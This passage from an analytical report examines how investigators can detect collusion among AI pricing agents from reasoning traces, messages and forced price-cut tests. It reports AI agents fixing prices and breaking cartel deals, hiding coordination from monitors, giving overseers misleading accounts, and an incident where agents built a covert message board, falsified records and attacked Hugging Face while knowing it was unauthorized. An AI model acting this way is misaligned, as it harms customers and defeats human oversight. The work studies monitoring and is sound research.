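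The other comparison concerns intentions. Lee and Park used keywords to class each trace as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classed each price as competitive if it was below the competitor's previous price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if the two were about equal. They then compared the shares of the three classes over the whole run, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z Q^S_z \log_2\frac{Q^S_z}{M_z} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z Q^B_z \log_2\frac{Q^B_z}{M_z}$$

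where $Q^S$ holds the shares for the traces, $Q^B$ those for the prices, and $M$ the average of the two. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

Sonnet's divergence was low, at 0.10, which Lee and Park take to mean that its agents priced cooperatively when they stated cooperative intent. But the measure counts an agent that matches its rival's price as neutral, even at the monopoly price. If two agents charged 1.90 throughout and said in every trace that they were cooperating, the divergence would be 1, the worst possible score for honesty. If an agent matched its rival in every round, a divergence of 0.10 would mean that the keywords had classed about four fifths of its traces as neutral. The measure also ignores timing, so an agent could write competitively in the first half of a run, price competitively in the second half, and score a perfect 0.

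| Model | Published Δ | Δ with corrected benchmarks | Agreement on causes | Divergence of intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

The published values of Δ appear to be too high. Lee and Park give the competitive profit as 0.183 per potential customer and the monopoly profit as 0.316, but the demand formula yields 0.223 and 0.3375. With their benchmarks, agents that earned the competitive profit would score 0.30 instead of 0, and a perfect cartel would score 1.16 instead of 1. Several models did reach 1.16 in their highest-scoring rounds, although no pair of firms can earn more than the monopoly profit. With the corrected figures, Sonnet is still the most collusive model by this measure and GPT-5 is still above the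 competitive level, but Haiku's average profit is close to competitive and Mistral's is below it.

Lee and Park's title states that monitoring the chain of thought "cannot detect" collusion, which is stronger than their evidence. They write that with the Claude models a regulator "could identify coordination from the reasoning alone". They argue that nothing would prompt the regulator to look, since the reasoning would match the prices. That is a good argument against using unfaithfulness as an alarm for collusion, but not against reading the traces. Lee and Park also did not test a monitor, for instance by giving a reader traces from collusive and competitive markets and counting how many the reader sorted correctly.

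The experiment is too small to establish that faithfulness and collusion are unrelated. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between Δ and the score for causes was −0.30. With nine models, a correlation has to be about 0.7 in either direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation. GPT-5's first place also depends on which claims are counted. When Lee and Park kept only claims that appeared in at least 20% of rounds, its score fell to 0.77 and Qwen-2.5 14B, a small open model, scored slightly higher. They checked the extraction of claims against their own reading of 40 traces, and it did well, but all 40 came from GPT-5 and a Qwen model, so the check did not cover Sonnet.

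### Changing the prices but not the ratings

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested monitors after an intervention on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers changed the model's internal activity while it was reasoning, to see whether what it wrote would change along with the prices it set.

The researchers took ten ordinary markets of 300 rounds each and ran ten short continuations from every round to estimate how profitable the market would be from then on. They then picked out the 50 rounds that had raised future profits most and the 50 that had lowered them most. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The researchers used the contrast between the two groups to build one such list, called a steering vector. They added multiples of this vector to one layer, about two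 thirds of the way through the model, as the agents wrote.

| Steering | Average price | Δ | Judge's probability of collusion | Judge's probability of a price increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1.49 | 0.01 | 32.4% | 49.5% |
| −15 | 1.53 | 0.16 | 32.8% | 51.0% |
| None | 1.67 | 0.44 | 34.3% | 54.9% |
| +35 | 1.74 | 0.63 | 32.4% | 53.1% |
| +50 | 1.77 | 0.78 | 33.7% | 54.4% |

A language model judged from the agent's reasoning whether it was colluding with the other agent over prices, and the table gives the probability the judge assigned to "yes". That probability hardly changed as the market went from almost perfectly competitive to 78% of the way to monopoly profits. Seven different judges did no better. The combined correlation between their judgments and the strength of the steering was 0.03. When they rated collusion from 1 to 10, the correlation was −0.28, so if anything the ratings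 tended to fall as prices rose.

The judges' ratings did respond when the researchers ordered the agents to collude. It is unclear whether the flat ratings in the steering experiment were a mistake. The judges had to say whether the agents were colluding, but the researchers measured only prices and profits, and never forced a price cut to see whether the steered agents would punish it. If the steering simply made the agents prefer higher prices, a careful reader should not have reported more collusion. The researchers added the vector at every step of writing, including the price itself, so it might also have raised the final price directly and left the reasoning before it largely unchanged. They did not test whether this happened.

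The text did show a faint sign of the change. The judge's estimate of the probability that the reasoning pointed to a price increase had a correlation of 0.77 with the strength of the steering. This was the only significant result among 12 correlations between steering and text, and if the 12 were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant correlation nearly half the time. Even if the effect is real, it is tiny. The estimate was 49.5% at one extreme of the steering and 54.4% at the other. If those figures corresponded to how often traces discuss raising prices, such a trace would be weak evidence, since it would be only about 1.1 times as likely at one extreme as at the other.

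The researchers conclude that reasoning traces "were never a reliable indicator" of the process behind the prices. Their experiment shows that prices and reasoning may no longer match when someone alters the model's internals to change one of them, but not how often they mismatch in unaltered agents. A simple check would be to compare the ratings across unsteered markets, some of which must have been more profitable than others.

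### Forcing a price cut in a copied market

Lee and Park's study and the steering experiment both used high profits as the sign of collusion. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, measured punishment directly. They copied a running market, including each agent's history, notes and instructions, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and let both versions continue. The rival's response to the cut is the difference between its next price in the copy and its next price in the original.

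Suppose both agents charge 1.81, and one agent's price is then forced down to 1.63 in a copy of the run. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but 1.81 in the original, its response is 1, meaning it fully matched the cut. Language models choose partly at random, so Tran and Yu used the same random numbers in both versions. Without a forced cut, copies of the open models gave identical replies in 94–98% of cases. Copies of OpenAI's models did so in only 23–45%, which makes those measurements noisier without biasing them towards either result.

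Even without collusion, a firm that cares only about this round's profit will usually respond to a competitor's price cut by cutting its own price 29% to 44% as much. Tran and Yu therefore looked for a clearly larger response, and also calculated whether the original cut was profitable. When both firms charge 1.81, each earns 32.8 a round. A firm that cuts to 1.63 earns 36.7 that round, but if it returns to 1.81 in the next round while its rival charges 1.63, it earns only 23.0. A single round of matching therefore leaves it with less over the two rounds than if both firms had stayed at 1.81.

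The method detected agents that were known to punish price cuts. Q-learning programs responded to a cut with one 1.3 times as large, and an agent instructed to punish responded with one 1.72 times as large. Among nine models that Tran and Yu did not instruct to punish, only GPT-5.2 did so. It matched 10% cuts almost exactly (a ratio of 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a firm that cares only about the current round). But only two of its eight markets settled at cartel-like prices between the competitive and monopoly levels, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

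They compared these responses with how often the agents wrote "price war" or a form of "retaliate":

| Agent | Replies with those words | Response to a cut | Response without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, told that only the current round counts | 2% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 15% | 0.25 | 0.3–0.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
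| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | 0% | 1.72 | 0.3–0.4 |

(The forced cut was 10%, except for the Qwen3-8B agents, where it was to the most profitable price for that round.)

Tran and Yu's summary, "What agents write is not what they do", is right for most of the agents that mentioned price wars, since they did not punish. However, the one model that punished without instructions also mentioned price wars far more often than any other, and it nearly stopped mentioning them when the future no longer counted. Since only one of the nine models did this, it could be a coincidence, but it hardly suggests that the words are worthless as evidence. In a separate market where agents traded an asset, what they wrote matched what they did. Agents without orders to punish almost never wrote about punishment, and none of them punished.

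An agent may punish price cuts even if a search of its notes finds no mention of retaliation. The agent in the last row punished cuts more severely than GPT-5.2 did, but never mentioned price wars or retaliation in its ordinary replies. Its prices had not varied, so it had no cut to write about. The evidence was in its instructions, and an investigator who had only its notes would have missed it.

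Agents that write about price wars and then don't retaliate against a price cut may not be contradicting themselves, since an agent that wants to avoid a price war has a good reason not to retaliate. A note expressing fear of a price war shows at most that the agent expects the other firm to punish a cut, not that the agent would punish one itself.

Tran and Yu produced agents of both kinds by training a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents. Against an opponent that always copied the model's last price, the model learned to keep its price high. Against one that often undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts. When the researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about 2.00 and earned the same profits. The agents in the first pair kept their prices high as if a cut would be punished, but a 10% cut was profitable because the other agent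 ignored it. In the second pair, the other agent matched the cut, so the cut lost money. Only four of nine training runs produced a pair that enforced high prices in this way.

### Rules in the plans

Besides worries about price wars, some of GPT-5.2's plans included a specific rule for responding to a competitor's price cut. One plan's rule was to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". Tran and Yu read every agent's final plans and counted those with a rule for matching a lower price. Such rules were about five times as common in files from GPT-5.2, which punished (9 of 16), as in files from the two gpt-oss models, which did not (8 of 72).

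A rule that is still in the plans at the end of a run is better evidence than a mention of price wars somewhere in the file, because it is rarer in innocent files. The gpt-oss agents mentioned price wars in only 5% of replies, but if those mentions were randomly distributed, nearly every agent would have made at least one over 100 rounds. However, the figure of five comes from one punishing model in eight markets, and it compares different models, which may simply write different kinds of plans.

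The rule also didn't control the price on its own. The researchers rebuilt one of the cartel-like markets with the same prices, history and plans, but told the agents that only the current round's profit counted. The agents still read the rule that they should match any cut, but they followed four forced cuts by only 0.40 on average, about as much as a firm with no interest in the future would. With the original instructions, they had matched every cut in full. The plan was therefore a good description of GPT-5.2's behavior only under the original instructions, so an investigator who reruns an agent to test a passage has to keep the instructions exactly as they were.

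The audit has limits. Tran and Yu forced price cuts that lasted only one round, so they could have missed an agent that punishes only persistent undercutting. They did not test GPT-4, whose notes about price wars prompted much of this research, or any Claude model. The loss from a cut is also limited evidence of punishment. In the rebuilt market, where the agents did not punish, cuts lost about as much money as before, partly because the agent that had made the cut priced differently afterwards. For GPT-5.2, Tran and Yu therefore rely on the size of the response to a cut.

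### Reading the two agents' files

An explicit statement in an agent's reasoning deserves more weight than the absence of one. The hint experiments measure omissions, so they give reason to doubt that a trace is complete, but much less reason to think that an agent made up a rule it wrote down, such as matching any price cut. An investigator who finds such a rule can test it by forcing a price cut and checking whether the agent responds as it wrote. If the traces contain no such rule, the agent may still punish cuts, particularly if nobody cut the price while the firm was keeping records.

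The line about avoiding "drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war" is weaker evidence of collusion than a rule for matching price cuts. It may mean the agent keeps its price at 1.70 because it fears retaliation. But two agents with the same fear could both charge 1.70 for months even if neither would retaliate. In Harrington's terms, the threat behind the high price would then not be credible.

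The note about price wars is compatible with all three possibilities, but a test in a copy of the market would help to separate them. The investigator could force one agent to cut its price from 1.70 to 1.53 for one round. In the next round, the other agent should charge about 1.53 if it matches cuts, about 1.63 if it only protects its current profit, and 1.70 if it ignores its competitor.

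## Messages between agents

Forcing a price cut can show whether one agent punishes another, but two agents can punish each other without having agreed to anything. Suppose the two agents at 1.70 could also email each other, and one wrote, "Let's both stay at 1.70." Unlike instructions or private notes, a message reaches the competitor, so one agent can make an offer and the other can accept it. That is much closer to a "meeting of minds" than two similar sets of notes.

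Sending a plan to a rival also changes its effect. A private plan to match every price cut doesn't deter the rival's first cut, because the rival learns of the plan only by cutting its price. If the agent emails the plan to the rival, it becomes a threat, and the rival may keep its price at 1.70 without trying a cut.

Messages are in one respect worse evidence than private reasoning, because an agent writes them to influence the reader and may promise a price it does not intend to charge. The law is also unclear on whether an exchange between two programs can be an agreement between two firms if nobody at either firm knew about it.

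### What to look for

Members of a cartel have to propose a price, accept it, check that the others are charging it and deal with those who aren't. Each activity can leave messages, and each has an innocent counterpart. The examples in the table come from *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an online report on simulated auctions in which agents could choose to chat.

| Activity | Example | Innocent counterpart |
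|---|---|---|
| Proposal | "Suggest minimum of 25 USD to maximize profits" | A seller quotes its price to a customer |
| Assent | "Agree with S3: let's set asks at 45 USD or higher" | A buyer accepts a supplier's offer |
| Monitoring | "S1's aggressive pricing hurting all sellers" | A firm tracks its competitors' public prices |
| Enforcement | "We need firmer commitment to 85+ asks" | A firm complains about a late delivery, or cuts its price to win back customers |

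Whether a message is suspicious often depends on who receives it. "I'll charge 70 next week" is ordinary business when a seller sends it to a customer, but suspicious when the seller sends it to a competitor.

The order of events also matters. If one agent proposes a price of 1.70, the other accepts, and both then move from 1.47 to 1.70, the whole sequence is far stronger evidence of collusion than any one step. An agent can also accept a proposal by acting on it without replying, as the film distributors did in *Interstate Circuit*. To check whether the proposal caused the price rise, an investigator with the saved files could delete the message and rerun the agent that received it.

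### Price floors in an optional chat

Each auction in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The agents submitted sealed bids and asks (the prices at which they were willing to buy or sell), and the price of each trade was halfway between the matched bid and ask. Their instructions gave them one goal, to maximise total profit. The instructions also described a messaging system similar to WhatsApp, without suggesting a use for it, and told the agents they could stay silent.

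Sellers running on models from every major developer used the chat to propose minimum prices. Some also took turns winning. One GPT-4o seller told another, "This round: you set 71, I set 70", and promised to let the other win the next round.

A language model, OpenAI's o3, then read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality out of 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with o3 itself at 51%.

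The quoted messages are good evidence that these models will propose price fixing without a hint from anyone. The percentages are less reliable, because o3 gave some of its highest scores to bargaining between a seller and a buyer. In a version where sellers could not message each other, a Claude Opus 4 seller told a buyer, "I'll ask 40, you bid 64, clearing at 52", and scored 9. A DeepSeek R1 seller agreed on a price with a buyer in the same way, added "Undercut others", and scored 10. Arranging a trade in advance may break an auction's rules, but undercutting other sellers is normal competition. Before asking a model to judge such messages, an investigator should tell it who competes with whom.

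### Messages, prices and profits

The chat logs also don't show whether talking raised prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared markets with and without messages between sellers. Each market had five sellers, whose cost was $80 per lot of metal, and five buyers, who valued each lot at $100. All ten agents ran on GPT-4.1. Every agent could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds, and trades were priced at the average of the matched bid and ask. In ten of the 20 sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers.

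Another model scored the sellers' private planning for signs of coordination without seeing their messages. The scores were clearly higher when the sellers could message each other. This confirmation is weaker than it seems, because a seller that has just received a proposal will probably discuss it in its planning, where the scoring model can read it.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested two kinds of pressure on sellers that could talk. In some sessions, the sellers were told that an overseer was reading their messages. In others, their chief executive sent them a note threatening to decommission them if they did not maintain healthy profit margins.

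| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and the executive's note | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and note | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

(The last column divides the profit by the margin over the $80 cost. It is only approximate, because the published price is an average over rounds, not over trades.)

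Sellers that could talk charged about $2.80 more but sold roughly half as many of the 150 possible lots, and earned less on average. Their asking prices stayed high, and buyers often refused to pay them. With ten sessions of each kind, chance could explain the differences in both price and profit. So the messages are much better evidence that the sellers tried to coordinate than that they benefited. An unsuccessful price-fixing agreement is still illegal in the United States, but an investigator who looked only for unusual profits would have missed these sellers.

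An average price slightly above $90 also does not in itself indicate collusion. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, halfway between cost and value, as the competitive price, but with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, any price between $80 and $100 lets everyone trade.

The executive's note raised the price far more than the ability to talk did, and warning the sellers about an overseer barely lowered it. However, the note also told each seller that management was tracking the average price of its trades. A seller trying to keep its average price high has a reason to refuse low bids whatever its competitors do. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may have kept their prices high without colluding.

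Without the note, the overseer did lower prices, but it also restricted what sellers could write. If it gave the messages its top score for collusion, all sellers had to keep their messages to five characters for the rest of the session. Some kept signalling with single symbols. The lower price therefore doesn't show whether the sellers obeyed the warning or just lost the ability to make detailed proposals.

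One seller's plan for its next message included sounding out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". If the message that followed was harmless, it might have been an honest attempt to follow the rules or an attempt to appear to follow them. A reader could not tell which from the message alone, but the private plan helps somewhat.

### Vending machines and broken promises

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests whether AI agents can run a simulated vending machine business for a year. In the competitive version, several agents have machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. When Claude Opus 4.6 took part in February 2026, it organised a cartel and, according to the website Claude World, recruited all three of its competitors. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the agent then wrote, "My pricing coordination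 worked!"

The agent made a proposal to its competitors, the price rose, and the agent connected the two in a comment. Together, these are stronger evidence than anything in the files of the two agents at 1.70. But the comment is only the agent's interpretation, since a competitor might have had its own reasons for charging more. The competitors' replies and their reasoning before the increase would be better evidence of why they raised their prices.

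In July 2026, Andon Labs ran a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the agents emailed one another under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

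The emails contain an offer and an acceptance, which is about as direct as evidence of an agreement can be. The prices show that Sol broke it by charging one cent less than the agreed minimum. But such a small cut mainly harms the other members of the cartel. Customers still pay nearly the full cartel price unless the others respond with deeper cuts. An investigator should therefore not conclude from the breach that the agreement had no effect on customers.

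An agent may also think about a cartel and never mention it to anyone. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Opus 4.8's private reasoning about a competitor called George, with whom it decided not to collude: "Colluding with George to raise prices together is risky and probably against the rules". An investigator with only the emails could not distinguish this agent from one that had never considered the idea. Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse because it feared the consequences, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about ethics. The difference matters because an agent that refuses for fear of being caught may accept when it thinks nobody is checking.

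Not all later models became more cautious. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to start price collusion, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* warns that a model may excuse bad conduct if it thinks no real people are affected, so these simulations are better evidence of what such messages look like than of how often they occur in real markets.

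### When words and actions differ

*Colosseum* compares what agents write with how their actions affect the group. Its agents work in teams that, for example, schedule meetings, assign software tasks or transfer patients between hospitals, so dividing up the work is part of their job. The researchers gave two members of each team a private channel and looked for signs that the pair had begun to favour itself.

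A judge model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. To measure the actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice:

$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i} r_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - r_i(x)$$

Here $r_i$ is agent i's reward, $x$ is the set of choices the agents made, and $x_{-i}$ is the choices of every agent except i. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the rest of the team minus the average regret of the pair. It is positive when the pair came closer to its best possible result than the others did. A separate measure, overall regret, is the gap between the best total reward and the team's actual total, and so indicates how much the pair harmed the common goal.

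The researchers tested 19 models and compared each model's runs with runs in which the team had only a public channel. In a second set of runs, they also told the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

| Change from the public channel alone | Private channel | Private channel and selfish instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the judge's score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

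*Colosseum* describes the first column as mostly hidden collusion, in which the pair gains an advantage without incriminating messages. The number of models alone is weak support for this. If private channels had no effect, the advantage would still rise by chance in about half of the models, and in 11 or more of the 19 about one time in three. It would rise in 15 or more only about one time in a hundred. Private channels also let the pair exchange more information, which may have helped it do its legitimate work better. The paper acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

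Some of the private messages look like ordinary teamwork. One agent told its partner which task it was taking and added, "Let's avoid duplicates". But if two competing firms used the same words to divide up customers, they would be colluding to share out the market.

The opposite mismatch, which the paper calls "collusion on paper", occurs when agents plan to collude but mostly choose harmless actions. They may have no way to carry out the plan. In the hospital task, the researchers told some pairs of agents to benefit themselves without lowering the team's total reward. Average regret was 0.02 to 0.08 for pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies, and 0.20 to 0.32 for pairs of hospital departments, which had fewer choices. The department pairs gained much less from the same instructions and private channel.

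Colluders can also interfere with each other. In the software task, some pairs falsely claimed authority over other agents or offered them favours. In the worst cases, the pair's own regret more than doubled because both members went for the same attractive task.

Across the 19 models, the judge's score and the pair's advantage correlated at −0.24 with the private channel alone and −0.14 with selfish instructions. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Writing style may partly explain the lack of a clear relationship. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely and its score did not change, while models with higher scores, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote at greater length and were more willing to coordinate. A judge may find more to object to in a wordy agent's messages even if a terse agent does as much harm.

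In a pricing case, if agents sent incriminating messages but prices stayed competitive, that would suggest a failed attempt to collude. High prices without such messages might come from tacit collusion, an innocent cause, or collusion through a channel the investigator has not found. *Colosseum* can measure harm with precision because the best possible result for every team is known. An investigator would first have to estimate what prices would have been without collusion.

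### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to reconstruct real coordination among agents from their messages. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag, but an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave each other messages by creating folders in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

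OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records on its premises for six days. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 63,000 messages, 6,000 shared files and 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning. The researchers had to establish from text whether many separate agents had followed a common plan, a problem familiar from cases of collusion between competing firms.

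The investigators first needed to know which agent had written each message, since the agents chose their own names and one accidentally posted as another. They took 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for who wrote each one. The search found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. The investigators could then compare a message with its author's reasoning at the time and with what the agents that read it did next.

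In one exchange, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent reasoned that the email would amount to social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access) and vetoed it. The first agent's reasoning then reads, "Clear VETO, do not email." The investigators could follow the request, the answer and its effect, so they did not have to guess whether the board's rules influenced the agents.

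The agents also used something like enforcement. When an agent that had promised to run an experiment likely to ruin its own task tried to put it off for two hours, another agent wrote "please honor commit". The first agent was reluctant but appears to have run the experiment.

Other evidence came from patterns across many agents. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. After one agent posted confirmation that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. If the agents had discovered the attack independently, they would have had no reason to join so soon after that message.

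Motive was harder to establish from the messages. The investigators had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in how the test's automatic scorer worked, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help the others. Most had several motives, but interest in the scorer seemed to be the main one for about 60%.

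Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, and submitting those would have earned a perfect score. They did not rely on these flags, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI was running no such check, but the agents' messages and reasoning recorded the false belief. An investigator who inferred the motive only from the real rules of the test, much as a court infers a firm's motive from its market, would have found no reason for the attack.

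The reasoning also showed that many agents knew the attack was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did.

### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the agents' activity on the board. A larger set, selected by searching for any use of the board, covered a little over 90%. While working on the larger set, they discovered that some agents had falsified records of their own commands, which affected about 7% of the transcripts. A competition authority that accepts a firm's own selection of its agent's files could miss important evidence in the same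 way.

Messages were easy to misread without context. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the main coordinator.

The three investigators had far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but could not rule them out. They had no time to check the figures on motive in detail.

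The investigators also could not rerun the attack to see whether an agent would still have joined without a particular message, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that the company had withdrawn from use. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved and search its training data for similar incidents, which it considers necessary for a full inquiry into causes.

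Without such tests, it is unclear how far the agents agreed to a common plan and how far they followed what they took to be orders. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. A pricing agent trained in the same way might accept a competitor's proposal only because it tends to follow instructions in messages. Its reply would look like agreement but would be weaker evidence that it had weighed the offer and decided to collude.

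## How coordination can drop out of the written record

Pricing agents could coordinate and leave almost no written record of it, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which left thousands of messages about what they were doing and why. Suppose the investigator collects the two pricing agents' files again a year later. Both agents still charge 1.70, and in tests each matches the other's price cuts, but the files no longer contain the line about price wars or anything similar.

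Coordination could be missing from the written record for several reasons. The agents may never have put their reasoning into words, or the software may not have kept it. They may give one account in private and another to the people who check on them. Training may have taught them to avoid certain words. They may also be hiding messages in text that looks ordinary.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions. Because one failure can show up in several places, it locates the failure at the earliest condition that isn't met. An investigator with uninformative files can likewise check whether the full text ever existed, and whether anyone kept it, before asking whether it is honest.

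### Reasoning that never reaches the files

Coordination does not require language. The Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues studied punished price cuts without producing any text. A language model can also use an idea without writing it down, because it does a lot of internal calculation before producing each word.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping a particular topic out of their reasoning when asked to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several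 of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the same tests, add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes. The better a model is at predicting text after its initial training, the more it can reason without writing. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives scores, can give it more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Training on model-generated text can do the same. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

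These results concern what models can do rather than what they usually do. AISI explicitly told its models to leave a topic out, and 凤凰网 notes that AISI gives no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI calls its two measures, reasoning without writing and control over written reasoning, imperfect proxies for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) gives a reason for this caution, reporting that across 12 models, the relationship between controlling the reasoning and being hard to monitor depended on the kinds of control and monitoring tested.

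A more ordinary problem is that the firm may never receive the reasoning that the model writes down. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed what AI companies gave their customers in May 2026. OpenAI provided the length of its models' reasoning and summaries of it, but not the text itself. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but some of its models, including Fable and Mythos, left the reasoning out by default. One Anthropic setting also let the model decide when and how much to reason, so some decisions might have no written reasoning.

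A firm that uses such a service with its default settings may have only prices and notes to hand over, even if it never tried to hide anything. If the firm has only summaries of the reasoning, another model has already selected what they include. A remark about price wars might be common in full traces but rare in summaries, so a measurement of its strength as evidence in one kind of text does not apply to the other.

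### Tasks that are too hard to do silently

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes readable reasoning as an opportunity for AI safety that might be fragile. Some evidence suggests that readable reasoning will not disappear entirely. Agents may still have to write out their reasoning for harder work, and much of the work that firms give them is far harder than a problem that would take a student 40 minutes. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that even recent models struggled to keep a topic out of their reasoning when that reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

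The same report covers a test in which models tried to escape simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards switched off but still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

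Keeping a price high is simple. The rule "charge what the competitor charged last time" takes no arithmetic, and a model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning can certainly follow it the same way. A pricing agent's reasoning is also usually only a few paragraphs long, so leaving something out is much easier than it would be over tens of thousands of words. Written reasoning would be more likely to reveal coordination if the agents had to divide up hundreds of customers, or work out from noisy sales figures whether a competitor had secretly cut its price.

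Even when a task requires written reasoning, the writing may omit what the investigator needs to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between monitoring the steps a model took and monitoring the influences on its answer. The distinction matters when the answer looks harmless but the reason for it is worrying, as with a price of 1.70. An agent might need to write out its estimate of demand at 1.57 and 1.70 and still not mention that it rejected 1.57 because it expected its competitor to retaliate.

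### Different accounts for different readers

If the agent does write about retaliation, it may do so only where the people checking on it are unlikely to look. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared the same pricing agents' private notes, public justifications, and a structured flag for disclosing their own conduct. The agents competed in two-firm markets where the overseer either just kept a log, asked the agent to revise its price once, or vetoed prices.

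| Model | Effect of oversight on its prices | How its notes treated the overseer's intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A veto brought them to the competitive level | As something the agent had discovered about the market |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | A request to revise took them past the competitive level | As a target to overshoot |
| GPT-5.4 mini | They stayed above the competitive level under all three kinds | As a wall to stay just under |

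The ranking of the kinds of oversight by effectiveness reversed between models. Anto and Vazquez report that the veto had about twice the effect of a request to revise on an index of pricing above the competitive level (−0.89 against −0.46).

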